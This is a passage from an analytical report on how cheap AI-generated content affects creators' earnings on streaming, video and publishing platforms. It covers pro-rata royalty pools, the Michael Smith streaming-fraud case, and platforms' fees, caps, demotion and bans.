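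Chaimanowong recommends a fixed bonus for every picture that earns more than a certain amount. Scarce kinds of picture earn the most, so the bonus goes mainly to those the model rarely makes, and the platform doesn't need an AI detector. In the example, a bonus of 20 cents per watercolour raises their share to 33% and cuts the share of creators using AI to 74%. If the platform keeps 40% of revenue, the bonus costs it nearly 7 cents per creator but brings in only about 1 cent more. Chaimanowong finds that such bonuses can raise a platform's profit, but that must depend on conditions such as a higher commission or viewers who respond more strongly when scarce pictures become available.

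All the harm here comes from the mismatch between the model's pictures and the audience's tastes. If the pictures were as varied as the tastes, the model would do no harm, even if everyone used it.

### A vanishing middle tier

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, predict that AI will remove the middle of the market. In their model, the cost of human work rises with the square of its quality, while AI work is cheap up to a quality ceiling and impossible above it. The least skilled creators leave, those in the middle use AI, and the most skilled keep working by hand, so nobody makes work that is only slightly better than the ceiling.

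Suppose the ceiling on AI quality is 5, and competition among AI users has pushed the price of anything up to that quality down to $1. The keenest buyers will pay $15 more for each extra unit of quality, and a human item of quality q costs q²/2 dollars to make. An item of quality 5.5 would sell for $8.50 and cost about $15, so no one would make it. Human work becomes worthwhile only at a quality of about 6.2, where the price and the cost are both about $19.40. The gap between 5 and 6.2 is the missing middle, and it moves up as models improve and the ceiling rises.

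Zhang and Zhang also simulated the transition with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers. Creators learned by trial and error whether to carry on, learn new skills, use AI or quit. Their incomes fell faster than they could retrain, so the market collapsed, then partly recovered. The survivors were those who had moved from technical skill towards ideas. The simulation isn't evidence that some creators would survive and others wouldn't, because Zhang and Zhang chose its settings to produce that outcome.

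The effect on consumers depends on how much they mind the clutter. Zhang and Zhang subtract from everyone's benefit a penalty that grows with the amount of AI content. With a small penalty, more AI content always raises total welfare. With a medium one, welfare rises and then falls, and with a large one, further growth in AI content sharply reduces it. They don't measure the penalty on any real platform.

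So far, the Kindle store has gained many more modestly read books since 2022, which has enlarged the middle of its market.

The model could still be right, since its missing tier consists of human work slightly better than what AI can do. AI books could replace human authors in the middle ranks, though the Kindle study found no such replacement. The fall in launch revenue for self-published novels could be an early sign of the squeeze that Zhang and Zhang predict. But AI-heavy novels have also reached the top 25 in their genres, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling that keeps AI out of the best work. A better test would follow individual authors with middling sales for several years and check whether they quit more often than authors who sell very little or a lot.

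### Where the pessimism comes from

The bleakest result, the human creator with 1% of the exposure, comes from assuming that a hundred items earn a hundred times as much exposure as one. Suppose instead that exposure grows with volume to the power r. The human's share in the two-person contest becomes

1 / (1 + (c_h / c_a)^r)

At a hundredfold cost gap, this is 1% when r is 1, 9% when r is 0.5, and 24% when r is 0.25. X's discount for repeated posts by one author reduces the reward for volume in a similar way, but every post keeps at least a quarter of its score, so for a very prolific author each extra post is again worth a constant amount.

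The result that viewers gain nothing from better content under engagement ranking depends on the assumption that all viewers are identical. In Hu and colleagues' model, creators put in less effort because the recommendation software reacts too slowly. The missing middle occurs only if there is a limit on the quality of AI content, and that limit has been rising.

The models by Chaimanowong and by Yao and colleagues also treat AI use as a single option that costs nothing. Zou's team uses AI for every video but still has to decide how carefully to check each one, and a checked video takes four to seven times as long to make as an unchecked one. In the contest above, a ranking rule would have to give the checked video four to seven times the exposure to put the two on equal terms, far less than a hundred times, and the software would still have to distinguish checked videos from unchecked ones.

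## Shared revenue pools, thinner payouts and fake plays

The models of creators' choices mostly treat exposure as income. On a real platform, a payment rule turns plays into money, and that rule affects whether one person's extra uploads cost other creators anything. Music services usually divide a revenue pool pro rata, meaning in proportion to plays:

payout_i = R × s_i / S

R is the money in the pool for the month, s_i is the number of plays of track i, and S is the number of plays of all tracks. The US Department of Justice's indictment in *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), a case about fake plays, explains that American services pay into separate pools for songwriters and for performers and their record companies. Each pool is generally a percentage of the service's revenue.

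Suppose a service has $1 million to share out in a month, and people play tracks made without AI 194 million times. A singer with 200,000 of those plays earns $1,031. AI-generated tracks then add 6 million plays, or 3% of the new total, which is the top of Deezer's range.

| | Plays that count | AI tracks receive | The singer receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI tracks | 194 million | $0 | $1,031 |
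| AI tracks, all their plays genuine | 200 million | $30,000 | $1,000 |
| AI tracks, 85% of their plays fake and removed | 194.9 million | $4,618 | $1,026 |

If the service misses the fake plays, the singer gets $1,000, and $25,500 of the AI tracks' $30,000 goes to whoever runs the bots. The example assumes that AI plays come on top of other listening. If people play AI tracks instead of other music, human artists get fewer plays rather than less money per play, but as a group they still lose 3%. They lose less only if AI music attracts new subscribers and increases R.

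Deezer calls the effect on human artists minimal, which fits a loss of about half a percent. The company also cites a forecast by CISAC, an international confederation of authors' societies, that nearly 25% of creators' revenues will be at risk by 2028. For AI tracks to cause a loss that large only by taking a share of the revenue pools, they would need about eight times the highest share of plays that Deezer now reports, and all of those plays would have to be genuine.

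R can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Spotify lowered songwriters' royalty rate in 2024 by bundling audiobooks into its premium subscription, according to King's College London's *Why musicians are leaving Spotify and what it means*.

### Two other ways to divide the money

A service could instead pay each subscriber's fee only to the artists that subscriber played:

payout_i = Σᵤ fᵤ × s_ui / Sᵤ

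Here fᵤ is the part of subscriber u's fee that goes to artists, s_ui is the number of times u played track i, and Sᵤ is u's total plays. Suppose Ann plays a jazz trio 100 times in a month, Ben plays AI-generated sleep music 900 times, and $7 of each fee goes to artists. Under pro rata payment, the trio gets $1.40 and the sleep music gets $12.60. If each subscriber's fee goes only to the artists they play, both get $7. Ben's sleep music plays can then reduce payouts only to other artists he plays.

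This helps artists whose fans listen a little and play few other acts, but it hurts artists whose fans leave music on all day. Many of the artists it hurts are ordinary human musicians.

When creators get a share of advertising revenue, such as YouTube's 55%, more uploads can lower what the average video earns without lowering the rate per view. Suppose 1,000 views of a long video bring in $5, so its creator gets $2.75. If uploads rise tenfold and total viewing stays the same, the average video falls from 1,000 views to 100 and earns about 28 cents, which is still $2.75 per thousand views.

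The same would happen in a music pool if total plays stayed the same, since R / S wouldn't change. The two systems differ when uploads bring extra plays, such as background music left running overnight or plays by bots. In a pool, those plays reduce what every other play earns. With an advertising share, each extra view can carry its own advertisement, and if the view is fake, the advertiser bears the immediate loss. Creators may still lose later if advertisers stop trusting the view counts and bid less.

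TikTok's creator fund was a fixed sum, so it didn't grow with viewing or with the company's income. Zou and Xu report that one well-known creator's pay fell from about 5 cents to 2.5 cents per thousand views as more people joined.

### Hiding fake plays among thousands of songs

Anyone who uses bots to play their own tracks can draw money from a shared pool, but an unknown song with a million plays looks suspicious. Spreading the plays over many songs attracts less suspicion, but making that many songs used to be expensive.

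Suppose a service investigates any unknown track with more than 2,000 plays a year, and each play pays half a cent. Someone could then hide a million fake plays by spreading them across 500 tracks, earning $5,000. If each track takes a musician $100 worth of work, the tracks cost $50,000 and the fraud loses money. It becomes worthwhile if each track costs between 20 cents and $2, because all 500 then cost between $100 and $1,000.

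The lower prices come from a contract in the Smith case. Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, worked out in October 2017 that his 1,040 bot accounts could each play about 636 songs a day. That made 661,440 plays a day, worth about $1.2 million a year at half a cent each. Each account would bring in about $95 a month, far more than a subscription costs, and Smith lowered that cost by buying family plans.

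Smith needed many songs so that his bots could play each one only a few times a day. Their plays would have averaged 13,000 a day per song across 50 songs, but fewer than seven across 100,000. He told his partners in 2018 that they needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". He tried using a music publicist's catalogue and selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs. Then the head of an AI music company agreed to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was more. Smith credited the songs to randomly named artists such as Calm Baseball and Calorie Event.

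This was years before Suno or Udio, and the songs only had to get past the services' checks. Better generators make the songs more convincing. *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms* (McEvoy, 2025) describes the same method as common practice, with a few thousand plays per song.

Fake accounts are harder to mass-produce than songs. Smith had as many as 10,000 at times, and he paid people to enter made-up names and addresses for them. He also spent $1.3 million of the proceeds on debit cards, largely to pay for subscriptions. McEvoy reports that criminals now also use AI to create and manage the bots, so this cost is probably falling too.

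### How much fraud there is

Deezer judged 8% of plays across its catalogue in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with up to 85% for AI tracks. In September 2025, Deezer (2025) had put the figure for AI tracks at up to 70%, and the increase could mean more fraud or better detection. Deezer removes the fake plays it finds before paying anyone.

Most fake plays went to music other than AI tracks. AI tracks had about 0.5% of plays in November 2025, so even if 85% of those were fake, they made up about 0.4% of all plays, or one-twentieth of the 8% that were fake. If AI tracks had 3% of plays, they would still account for only about a third of the fake ones. Some of the rest may have gone to tracks made partly with AI, which Deezer doesn't count as AI-generated.

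The 85% fake share also depends on Deezer's policy of not recommending AI tracks, which reduces genuine plays but not plays by bots that go straight to a song. If recommendations tripled the genuine plays and fraud stayed the same, the fake share would fall to 65%. Deezer says the main purpose of uploading AI tracks is evidently fraud, but its figures are for plays, not uploaders. A few people with bots could produce most of the plays while thousands of hobbyists upload songs that nobody hears.

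### The case against Michael Smith

Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March 2026, and a federal judge in New York sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for closer to four years. The indictment had alleged more than $10 million in fraudulent royalties, and Smith agreed to return $8 million. Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, calls the case the first conviction of a streaming fraudster in the United States.

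His lawyers argued that the scheme barely affected any artist, which prosecutors and music industry groups disputed. The lawyers' argument was reasonable for an individual artist. Eight million dollars over about seven years is a little over $1 million a year, while streaming brought the industry more than $20 billion in 2024. If all artists shared the loss in proportion to their income, an artist earning $10,000 a year from streaming would have lost about 60 cents a year.

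The total from all fraudsters is much larger, though nobody has a good figure for it. Morgan Hayduk, whose company Beatdapp sells fraud detection, told McEvoy that the industry loses at least a billion dollars a year. He based this on the share of uploads that are AI-generated, which is weak evidence about plays. Fake plays at Deezer's rate of 8% would be worth about $1.6 billion worldwide if no service caught any, but Deezer catches at least those it counts, and the loss comes from fake plays that no service has detected.

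### Minimum plays and capped accounts

Spotify announced in November 2023 that a track would need at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months to earn recording royalties. Engadget's *Spotify confirms it won't offer payouts for songs with fewer than 1,000* reports that its stated aims included reducing fraud. Spotify says the rule makes payment fairer and more efficient without reducing the total it pays, according to RouteNote's *Why Spotify says its 1,000-stream rule is fairer than it looks*. Money that would have gone to tracks below the threshold goes to the tracks that meet it.

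At half a cent a play, the rule costs creators less than $5 a year per track, but the losses add up for people with many little-played tracks. A guitarist with 40 pieces that each get 600 plays a year used to earn $120 and now earns nothing. If a single piece got all 24,000 plays, the guitarist would still earn $120. Someone who uploads 10,000 AI tracks and gets 50 genuine plays for each loses $2,500 a year, so the rule makes mass uploading less attractive.

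The minimum does much less against bots. Smith's 241 million plays a year would have been enough to put 241,000 songs over it. A fraudster now has to give each song at least 1,000 plays, which makes the fraud a little easier to notice, but a song can still pass 1,000 plays without triggering an investigation.

Tony van Veen, who runs Disc Makers, which makes CDs and records for independent musicians, estimated that the rule cost independents $46.9 million in 2024, according to RouteNote's *How has Spotify’s 1,000-stream threshold affected indie artists?*. If his estimate counts only the unpaid tracks, the net loss must be smaller, because independent tracks above the minimum receive part of that money. In a survey of more than 70 independent labels in South East Europe, 65% reported a significant effect on revenue and 92% opposed the changes, according to CMU's *Artists from South East Europe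 at risk of cultural erasure*. Labels with large catalogues were hit hardest, as the guitarist's example would predict. These are unaudited assessments by labels that nearly all dislike the rule.

Magali Eben, who teaches competition law, raises a different objection in CREATe's *Rethinking Royalties* (2023). She notes that the rule gives more weight to professional artists' music, and that a service that probably dominates its market may be treating creators unequally.

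Spotify also deletes spam. In 2025 it reported removing more than 75 million spam tracks in 12 months, according to the law firm Venable's article *Fraud and the Collapse of Scarcity* (2026). In October 2026 it again gave a figure of more than 75 million, but without giving a time period, as EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) points out. The second figure may repeat the first. McNeal (2026), in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, treats the removals as a campaign against AI music, but Spotify describes the tracks as spam, which people can also make by hand. Deleting a track nobody plays saves storage but doesn't change other artists' pay, because the track's share of the pool was already zero.

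Deezer's payment model targets accounts instead of songs. Once a user passes 1,000 plays, further plays earn a much lower rate. The table shows what one of Smith's bot accounts would bring in by playing 19,080 songs in 30 days, if the limit applies monthly. It assumes a $10 subscription, of which $7 goes to artists.

| Payment rule | Royalties from one bot account in a month |
| --- | --- |
| Pro rata | $95 |
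| Pro rata, with nothing paid after 1,000 plays | $5 |
| The account's fee goes only to what it played | $7 |

The fraud is profitable only under the pro-rata rule without a cap. The second row is stricter than Deezer's rule, since Deezer still pays something for plays beyond the limit. If Deezer paid a tenth of the usual rate for those plays, the account would bring in $14 and still make a profit. It would lose money only if the reduced rate were below about a twentieth of the usual rate. Neither the cap nor the third rule stops someone who uses stolen accounts, because another person pays the subscription.

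Unlike Spotify's minimum, the cap favours small human artists. It has no effect on an artist with 50 listeners who each play a few songs a day, but it hurts artists whose fans listen for many hours, including people who make music for studying or sleeping.

TikTok closed its fixed fund in December 2023 and moved creators to a programme that pays for videos longer than a minute. The change helps people who make longer videos and hurts those who make short clips. The length requirement does little to keep out AI-made videos, since Zou's team already uses AI to make five-minute videos quickly.

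### What creators can sell instead

A thousand fans who each pay a musician $5 a month bring in $5,000 a month before fees. At half a cent a play, the musician would need a million plays a month to earn as much. Other people's uploads don't reduce a membership fee, and bots can't take a share of it, so cheap production gives creators a reason to sell memberships, concert tickets, commissions and sponsorship.

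Zou and Xu expect such a shift. They think people who make videos to meet a practical need may turn to businesses that pay them directly, while people with something of their own to express may earn a living from audiences who want a particular piece. They present this as an idea, without figures for what creators earn this way. By comparison, a popular article of Zou's on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing app, earned between a dozen and a hundred or so yuan in shared revenue, roughly $2 to $15.

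There is some demand for a particular person's work. Wendel reports that in the 2026 Ipsos survey for Deezer, 54% of people thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45% accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering. These opinions are about artists people already like, and the survey didn't cover whether they would pay for a membership or a ticket.

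Musicians already had income outside streaming. McEvoy puts worldwide recorded-music revenue at $29.6 billion in 2024. Streaming accounted for $20 billion, so just under a third came from other sources, and the total excludes concert tickets. One year's figures can't show whether the share from other sources is growing.

Selling directly doesn't protect creators from AI if they find their customers on a crowded platform. On Pixiv, illustrators who posted links to payment sites cut their uploads more than other illustrators did after AI pictures arrived. Commissions face the same competition as stock images and freelance coding jobs. Fake plays can also hurt touring income, because musicians use streaming data to plan tours, as McEvoy notes. Smith's bots used private networks to hide that they were all playing from his home. A band that chose a city because bots appeared to be listening there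 could lose money on a show that few people attend.

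## Fees, caps, demotion and removal: how platforms limit supply

Spotify's minimum of 1,000 plays and Deezer's limit on heavy accounts take effect when the platforms pay royalties. A platform can also act earlier, by making uploads harder or keeping items out of recommendations, or later, by deleting items. Any of these rules will stop some honest beginners along with the mass producers.

### Before upload: fees, daily caps and closed doors

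An upload fee works like the production cost that AI removed. In the earlier example, a successful video earned $3,000, so someone who spent $10 worth of time on each video could expect to profit if more than 1 in 300 succeeded. A $100 fee, refunded if the video succeeds, raises that threshold to about 1 in 28. A creator with an even chance of success loses only $50 per video to the fee on average, but has to put up $100 before earning anything, which is harder for a teenager or someone in a poor country.

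Since June 2017, Steam, the biggest online shop for PC games, has charged developers $100 to list each game, which it returns once the game has earned $1,000. Steam's owner, Valve, had considered fees of up to $5,000. The fee replaced a public vote, in which some developers gathered votes by promising free copies. The number of new games per year rose from fewer than 5,000 in 2016 to more than 18,000 in 2024, so the fee probably let in more games than the vote had. The fee is small compared with the cost of months of programming, but it would be the main cost of a game made with AI in an afternoon.

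Higher costs can keep out good work too, as Europe's privacy law probably did with some apps on Google Play.

Upload fees suit online shops better than video feeds. People upload more than 20 million videos a day to YouTube, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026). Showing each one to 100 trial viewers would take more than two billion views a day. If a thousand views bring in $5 of advertising, each video's trial uses views worth 50 cents. A 50-cent fee would cover that and cost somebody who uploads 20 videos a day $10, but it would also put off people who only want to post a video of a birthday party. A platform could instead charge only people who want strangers to see their videos.

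Amazon instead limited uploads to its self-publishing service, setting a maximum of three new titles a day per account in September 2023, as Zou and Xu note. The cap doesn't affect an ordinary novelist, but it still allows 1,095 books a year. The romance writer who released more than 200 novels in a year used less than a fifth of that. By late 2025 the Kindle store was gaining more than 300,000 e-books a month, which about 3,300 accounts could supply by uploading the maximum every day. Monthly releases kept rising after the cap, and so did the share of new books with AI text. The cap may have stopped a few people from uploading hundreds of books a day, but it was too high to affect the total much.

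A lower cap would affect people who work fast and check what they make. Zou's team finishes three to five checked videos a day, so a cap of three would delay some of those videos, while somebody making twenty unchecked videos a day would need seven accounts to post them all. How well a cap works therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account. If a fake account costs $5 and lasts a month, at three uploads a day it adds less than 6 cents to the cost of each video. If the platform requires identity documents and a stolen set costs $200, the account adds more than $2 per video. Most honest people can show a document for free, but some have none, and others have good reasons to stay anonymous.

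Identity checks can also favour people who are already known. Spotify has verified hundreds of thousands of artist profiles as belonging to real people, and says that most of these artists are independent and that together they make up more than 99% of the artists its listeners actively search for. Few listeners search for a singer who has just released a first song, so this figure could be high even if many new artists were unverified.

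A fairly small number of machine-written submissions can overwhelm editors who read every one. *Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine, blocked more than 500 of them in the first twenty days of February 2023, or about 25 a day. The editors couldn't keep up and closed submissions to everyone, including honest writers, until March.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written with generative AI in December 2022, partly because its moderators couldn't keep up with the number of them. In June 2023 many of the volunteer moderators went on strike after the company restricted how they could remove suspected AI answers. The company was concerned that moderators were suspending people who had written their own answers.

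Zou and Xu see a general conflict because platforms must ease entry to find new talent and restrict it to keep out mass production. These aims rarely clashed when making content took enough effort to deter nearly everyone who wasn't serious.

### At ranking: from Panda to exclusion

Google faced a similar problem with web pages. Demand Media published thousands of cheap articles a day, written to match what people typed into search engines, and other content farms did the same. In 2011 Google released Panda, a change to its ranking software that pushed down low-quality sites and affected about 11.8% of searches in the United States. That figure doesn't show how many of the sites deserved to be demoted. Panda also judged sites as a whole, so a site with many weak pages could lose visitors to its good ones. Demand Media cut back on cheap articles in the months after the release.

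Demotion hurt content farms because their articles cost money to make. Suppose an article costs $15 and earns $25 from search visitors over its lifetime. If Google halves its traffic, the article earns only $12.50 and loses money. An AI article that costs 10 cents would still make a profit after losing 99% of its traffic. A partial demotion that would have ruined Demand Media may do little to hurt someone using a language model, and several platforms have moved to complete exclusion.

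Deezer already keeps fully AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations. Snapchat has announced that it will stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its short-video feed (Hutchinson, 2026, *Can the apps stop AI slop?*). Spotify's rule, announced in August 2026, applies to artists whose public identity looks like a photorealistic, AI-generated person. Their profiles get an "AI Persona" badge, and Spotify leaves their music out of recommendations unless, for example, the listener follows such artists. Artists can declare an AI persona themselves. Spotify also reviews profiles, starting with those whose audience passes a certain size, and lets artists appeal.

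Complete Music Update (2026), a music trade publication, points out that people behind AI personas may be reluctant to declare something that loses them their recommendations. They may not need to lie either, because the badge doesn't depend on how the music was made. Someone who generates songs and uses a cartoon or a landscape as the profile picture seems to fall outside the rule, as does a real person who uploads generated songs under their own name. Spotify doesn't lower a track's ranking for using AI, according to The Fader's *Tidal cracked down on AI music. Here’s how other streaming platforms compare* (2026), though it has a separate filter for mass uploads, duplicates, very short tracks and titles written to trick the search function. Someone with thousands of little-played artist names might never reach the audience size at which reviews begin.

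Deezer's rule has a different gap because it covers only fully generated tracks. A person can get round it by recording one real instrument or a vocal line, though this at least restores some of the work that each song used to take.

Honest musicians lose out when the detector makes a mistake. Even at its low stated false-alarm rate, Deezer could be excluding up to about ten human-made tracks a day, or 3,500 a year. A famous band would soon notice and complain, but a beginner with no listeners might think that nobody liked the song. Some text detectors make far more mistakes, and an exclusion rule based on those would be indefensible.

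A subscription service probably loses very little by excluding AI music. Oliver Schusser, who runs Apple Music, put AI music at below 0.5% of use in April 2026, though it made up more than a third of what the service received each month, according to The Next Web's *Apple Music will label AI songs*. Apple hasn't announced that it excludes AI music from recommendations, so the low share is some evidence that AI music gets few plays even when it isn't excluded. But nobody outside Apple knows how its software treats new tracks from unknown artists, and most of those get few plays whether people or AI made them.

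Other social platforms have done less or tackled a different problem. Hutchinson lists more labelling and user education at TikTok, tougher action against AI spam at Reddit, and a way for LinkedIn's users to report AI-written comments. Instagram's changes concern consent; for example, people can opt out of having others remix their posts with AI. The Spanish news site Qué! reports in *LinkedIn, Instagram, YouTube y TikTok ya penalizan el 'AI slop'* (2026) that the four platforms named in the title now penalise generic content, which would be a form of demotion.

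### At payment: YouTube's rules

In early 2018, after advertisers complained about the videos their ads appeared beside, YouTube raised its requirements for sharing advertising revenue. A channel now needed 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the previous 12 months. YouTube said that 99% of the affected channels had earned less than $100 in the previous year. Most of them therefore lost little money, but the change removed an early source of income for beginners.

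Thresholds based on a channel's total watch time favour people who upload a lot. Suppose someone uploads 20 videos a day, and each gets only 100 trial viewers who watch for a minute and a half. Each video adds two and a half hours of viewing, so the channel reaches 4,000 hours in 80 days without a single popular video. Someone who makes one five-minute video a month needs 4,000 complete views of each to reach that total in a year. The subscriber requirement is a better filter, because the mass uploader would have to persuade one viewer in 160 to subscribe.

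YouTube's policy on "inauthentic content" covers videos that seem to be made from a template with little variation, or that someone could easily repeat at scale. A channel may use the same introduction every time as long as the substance of each video differs. YouTube applies the rule to whole channels, so a creator can lose all their advertising income over a few videos that break it.

In July 2026 YouTube rewrote this guidance and named three kinds of content that can't earn money:

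- generic or repetitive videos, such as slideshows, or stories in which the same characters keep meeting the same fate
- "unsatisfying or off-putting" ones, such as series about animals in exaggerated distress, or unrelated AI clips joined together to shock people
- AI-generated people who pose as experts and give advice on health, law, money or politics

A spokesperson told Tubefilter that "this is not a new policy". AI videos can still earn money, as TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) points out. Zou's explainers would probably qualify, since each one covers a different subject and Zou checks it. A video of an AI-generated doctor recommending herbal cures would not qualify, even if it were well made.

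YouTube says its reviewers can't check every video and may concentrate on a channel's main theme, its newest and most-viewed videos, and those that account for most of its viewing time. A mass producer could keep those videos varied and use templates for the rest. Opening a second channel is riskier, because YouTube forbids people to use new channels to get around a penalty and may close all of a creator's channels if they try. YouTube can probably enforce this rule better than Amazon can enforce its cap, because anyone who wants to be paid must give YouTube payment details.

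*YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports complaints that YouTube's software now favours hosts who show their faces and penalises "faceless" videos made entirely by people. Faceless channels, whose makers never appear on camera, existed long before AI video. The complaints are creators' own accounts, and a channel can lose views for many reasons.

YouTube's written rules do give them reason to worry, though. Under its policy on reused material, a channel can lose its income if reviewers "cannot clearly tell" that the creator made the content. The policy's examples of acceptable videos include those that mainly feature the uploader. Someone who makes silent history videos from maps and old photographs would find it harder to show that the work is theirs, especially as a beginner with no reputation.

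Payment rules don't deter people who make their money elsewhere or aren't after money. *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (Stan, 2026) describes AI-generated channels with invented stories of economic collapse in American states run by Democrats. One falsely claimed that Walmart was closing hundreds of shops in California. Some of the videos were drawing hundreds of thousands of views in August 2026, weeks after YouTube rewrote its guidance.

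The music service Tidal shows the limits of payment rules more clearly. From 15 July 2026 it labelled fully AI-generated tracks, stopped paying royalties on them and barred them from direct sales to fans, according to The Next Web's *TIDAL will strip royalties from AI-generated music* (2026). Wholly AI-generated tracks still made up 43% of the tracks Tidal received in the 90 days before 24 November, and over 60% on 6 November, according to Giella (2026), in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*. If people uploaded AI music to Tidal for the royalties, the supply should have almost stopped.

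Tidal hasn't published a comparable figure from before July, so the share might have been higher without the rule. But the most likely explanation is that musicians use distributors, companies that send a song to dozens of services at once. Adding another service costs nothing, so musicians have no reason to leave out the one that doesn't pay. A payment rule would discourage production only if most of the big services adopted it.

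Apple has raised the cost of fraud instead. According to The Next Web, it redirected royalties from around two billion manipulated plays in 2025 to other artists and labels, and doubled its penalty fees in January 2026. Unlike an upload fee, a penalty costs honest beginners nothing unless bots play their songs.

### After the fact: removals and bans

In January 2026 YouTube closed 16 channels that had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views between them, according to Constantin. They had averaged about 290 million views each before YouTube acted. Closing such channels ends their future income and may deter others, but viewers have already spent time watching them. Sixteen channels is also a very small number on a site that receives 20 million videos a day.

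Tidal is replacing milder measures with a ban on fully AI-generated tracks. It announced on 24 November that from 9 December it will reject new ones and delete those it already has. Its distributors may no longer deliver them, so part of the checking will happen before upload. Songs made with some help from AI can stay. Tidal expects to delete 29 million tracks (Bonifacic, 2026, *Tidal is banning AI-generated music entirely*). It had already taken down more than 65,000 tracks that it suspected of impersonating real artists.

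When a service deletes on this scale, even a very good detector makes many mistakes. With Deezer's false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, a service that scanned 100 million human-made tracks would delete up to 10,000 of them. Deleting a song hurts the artist more than leaving it out of recommendations, because existing fans can no longer play it. A sensible service would tell the artist and allow an appeal before deleting anything.

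Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, went further in January 2026 by banning music made "wholly or in substantial part by AI" and reserving the right to remove tracks on suspicion (Ars Technica, *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform*, 2026). The law firm CMS doubts that Bandcamp can enforce the ban, because it appears to rely on manual reports and review, and listeners are bad at recognising AI tracks. Reviewers must also decide what counts as "substantial". A musician whose record sounds too clean may have to prove that a person made it.

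The table compares six music services' rules for fully AI-generated tracks in early December 2026.

| Service | Accepts them? | Recommends them? | Pays for them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandcamp | No | – | – |
| Tidal | Not from 9 December | – | Not since 15 July |
| Deezer | Yes, with a label | No | Yes, except for fake plays |
| Spotify | Yes | Yes, except for badged AI personas | Yes, above 1,000 plays a year |
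| Apple Music | Yes, with a compulsory tag | No restriction announced | Yes, except for fake plays |
| SoundCloud | Yes, without a label | No restriction reported | Yes |

Apple's tag depends on labels and distributors declaring what they send. Apple hasn't said what happens to those that don't, although Schusser says the company has its own software that can identify which AI model made a track. Reports disagree about a seventh service, Qobuz. The Fader and The Next Web report that it refuses fully AI-generated music, while Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties* describes a plan to label such tracks and remove only those involved in impersonation or fake plays.

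The best evidence on the effects of a ban comes from the stock-image site that Goldberg and Lam studied. Under the brand keywords, where the site banned AI images, sales of non-AI images held up better than elsewhere, but total sales grew less. A ban can therefore protect a good part of human creators' income, but it also removes items that buyers would have bought. Both effects would be much smaller on a music service where AI tracks get 1% of plays.

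### Filters that users switch on

A platform can also let each user decide whether to limit AI-generated content. Egbon (2026), in *You can block AI slop and spam on these social media platforms*, found in November that some sites have tools to filter out such content, while on others it takes dedicated effort. Pinterest lets people reduce the amount of AI-generated content in their feeds. Collins (2026), in *You can now turn off AI content and features on Canva*, reports that Canva, a design service with a large picture library, has added a switch that shows users fewer AI-generated pictures, though some still get through. According to Wendel, Deezer has promised a switch before the end of 2026 that will remove AI-generated tracks, albums and artists from search results.

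YouTube has no such switch. In *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It*, Oisin (2026) suggests paying for YouTube Premium, which removes all advertisements, including AI-generated ones, or spending less time on Shorts. Neither separates AI videos from other videos.

An optional filter does less harm to a creator whose work is wrongly flagged, because they lose only the users who have switched it on. For the same reason, it does little to limit mass producers. Many streaming users say they would like to filter out AI music, but people often keep default settings. If 5% switched the filter on, AI tracks would lose about 5% of their potential listeners, whereas Deezer's default exclusion affects everyone. A filter also depends on accurate labels or detection, and many AI videos carry no label.

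### Do platforms profit from what they police?

In Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* (August 2026), Tom May argues that video sites do less than music services to limit AI content because of how they earn money. He says every AI play on a subscription service takes money from other artists in the same pool, while YouTube sells advertising and gains from more videos and more viewing, whether or not people enjoy them. He adds that since 24 August YouTube has counted a view on a long video as soon as playback starts, instead of after 10 to 30 seconds. Creators fear that this will reward low-quality AI videos.

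A streaming service that pays out a fixed share of its income pays the same total whoever gets the plays, so AI tracks take money from artists, not from the service. The pressure on the service to limit these tracks comes mainly from record companies, whose catalogues it can't do without. A coalition led by the industry bodies RIAA and IFPI proposed a standard set of AI labels in the summer of 2026. No group of video makers has as much power over YouTube as record companies have over streaming services.

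The second half wrongly equates uploads with viewing. YouTube earns nothing from a video that nobody watches, but still has to store and check it. Zou and Xu list other reasons for an advertising-funded platform to limit mass production, including keeping its users, its advertisers and the creators who attract them. More uploads raise YouTube's income only if they make people watch for longer. The popularity of the 16 closed channels suggests that some AI videos may do that, but their viewers might otherwise have watched something else.

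YouTube explains its payment rules by pointing to advertisers. Its policy page warns that every creator earns less when advertisers lose trust, and it reserves the right to refund advertisers when a channel breaks the rules. YouTube also loses money when advertisers leave, since it keeps 45% of the revenue from long videos. But withdrawing a creator's pay costs YouTube less than it costs the creator, because since 2020 its terms have allowed it to place advertisements on channels outside its payment programme and keep all the revenue.

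Recommending fewer such videos would be a more convincing sign that YouTube wants to limit them, because YouTube would be giving up viewing time. To demote them, its software would have to recognise them before millions of people had watched them. Constantin reports that YouTube has been testing a survey asking viewers to rate videos for AI slop on a five-point scale.

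## What ranking systems maximise and how that may change

To rank a kind of video lower, a platform has to change the number its software maximises or add a rule that overrides it. YouTube and Facebook have both changed that number, usually after finding that creators or viewers could raise it without producing the benefit it was supposed to measure.

### From clicks to viewing time

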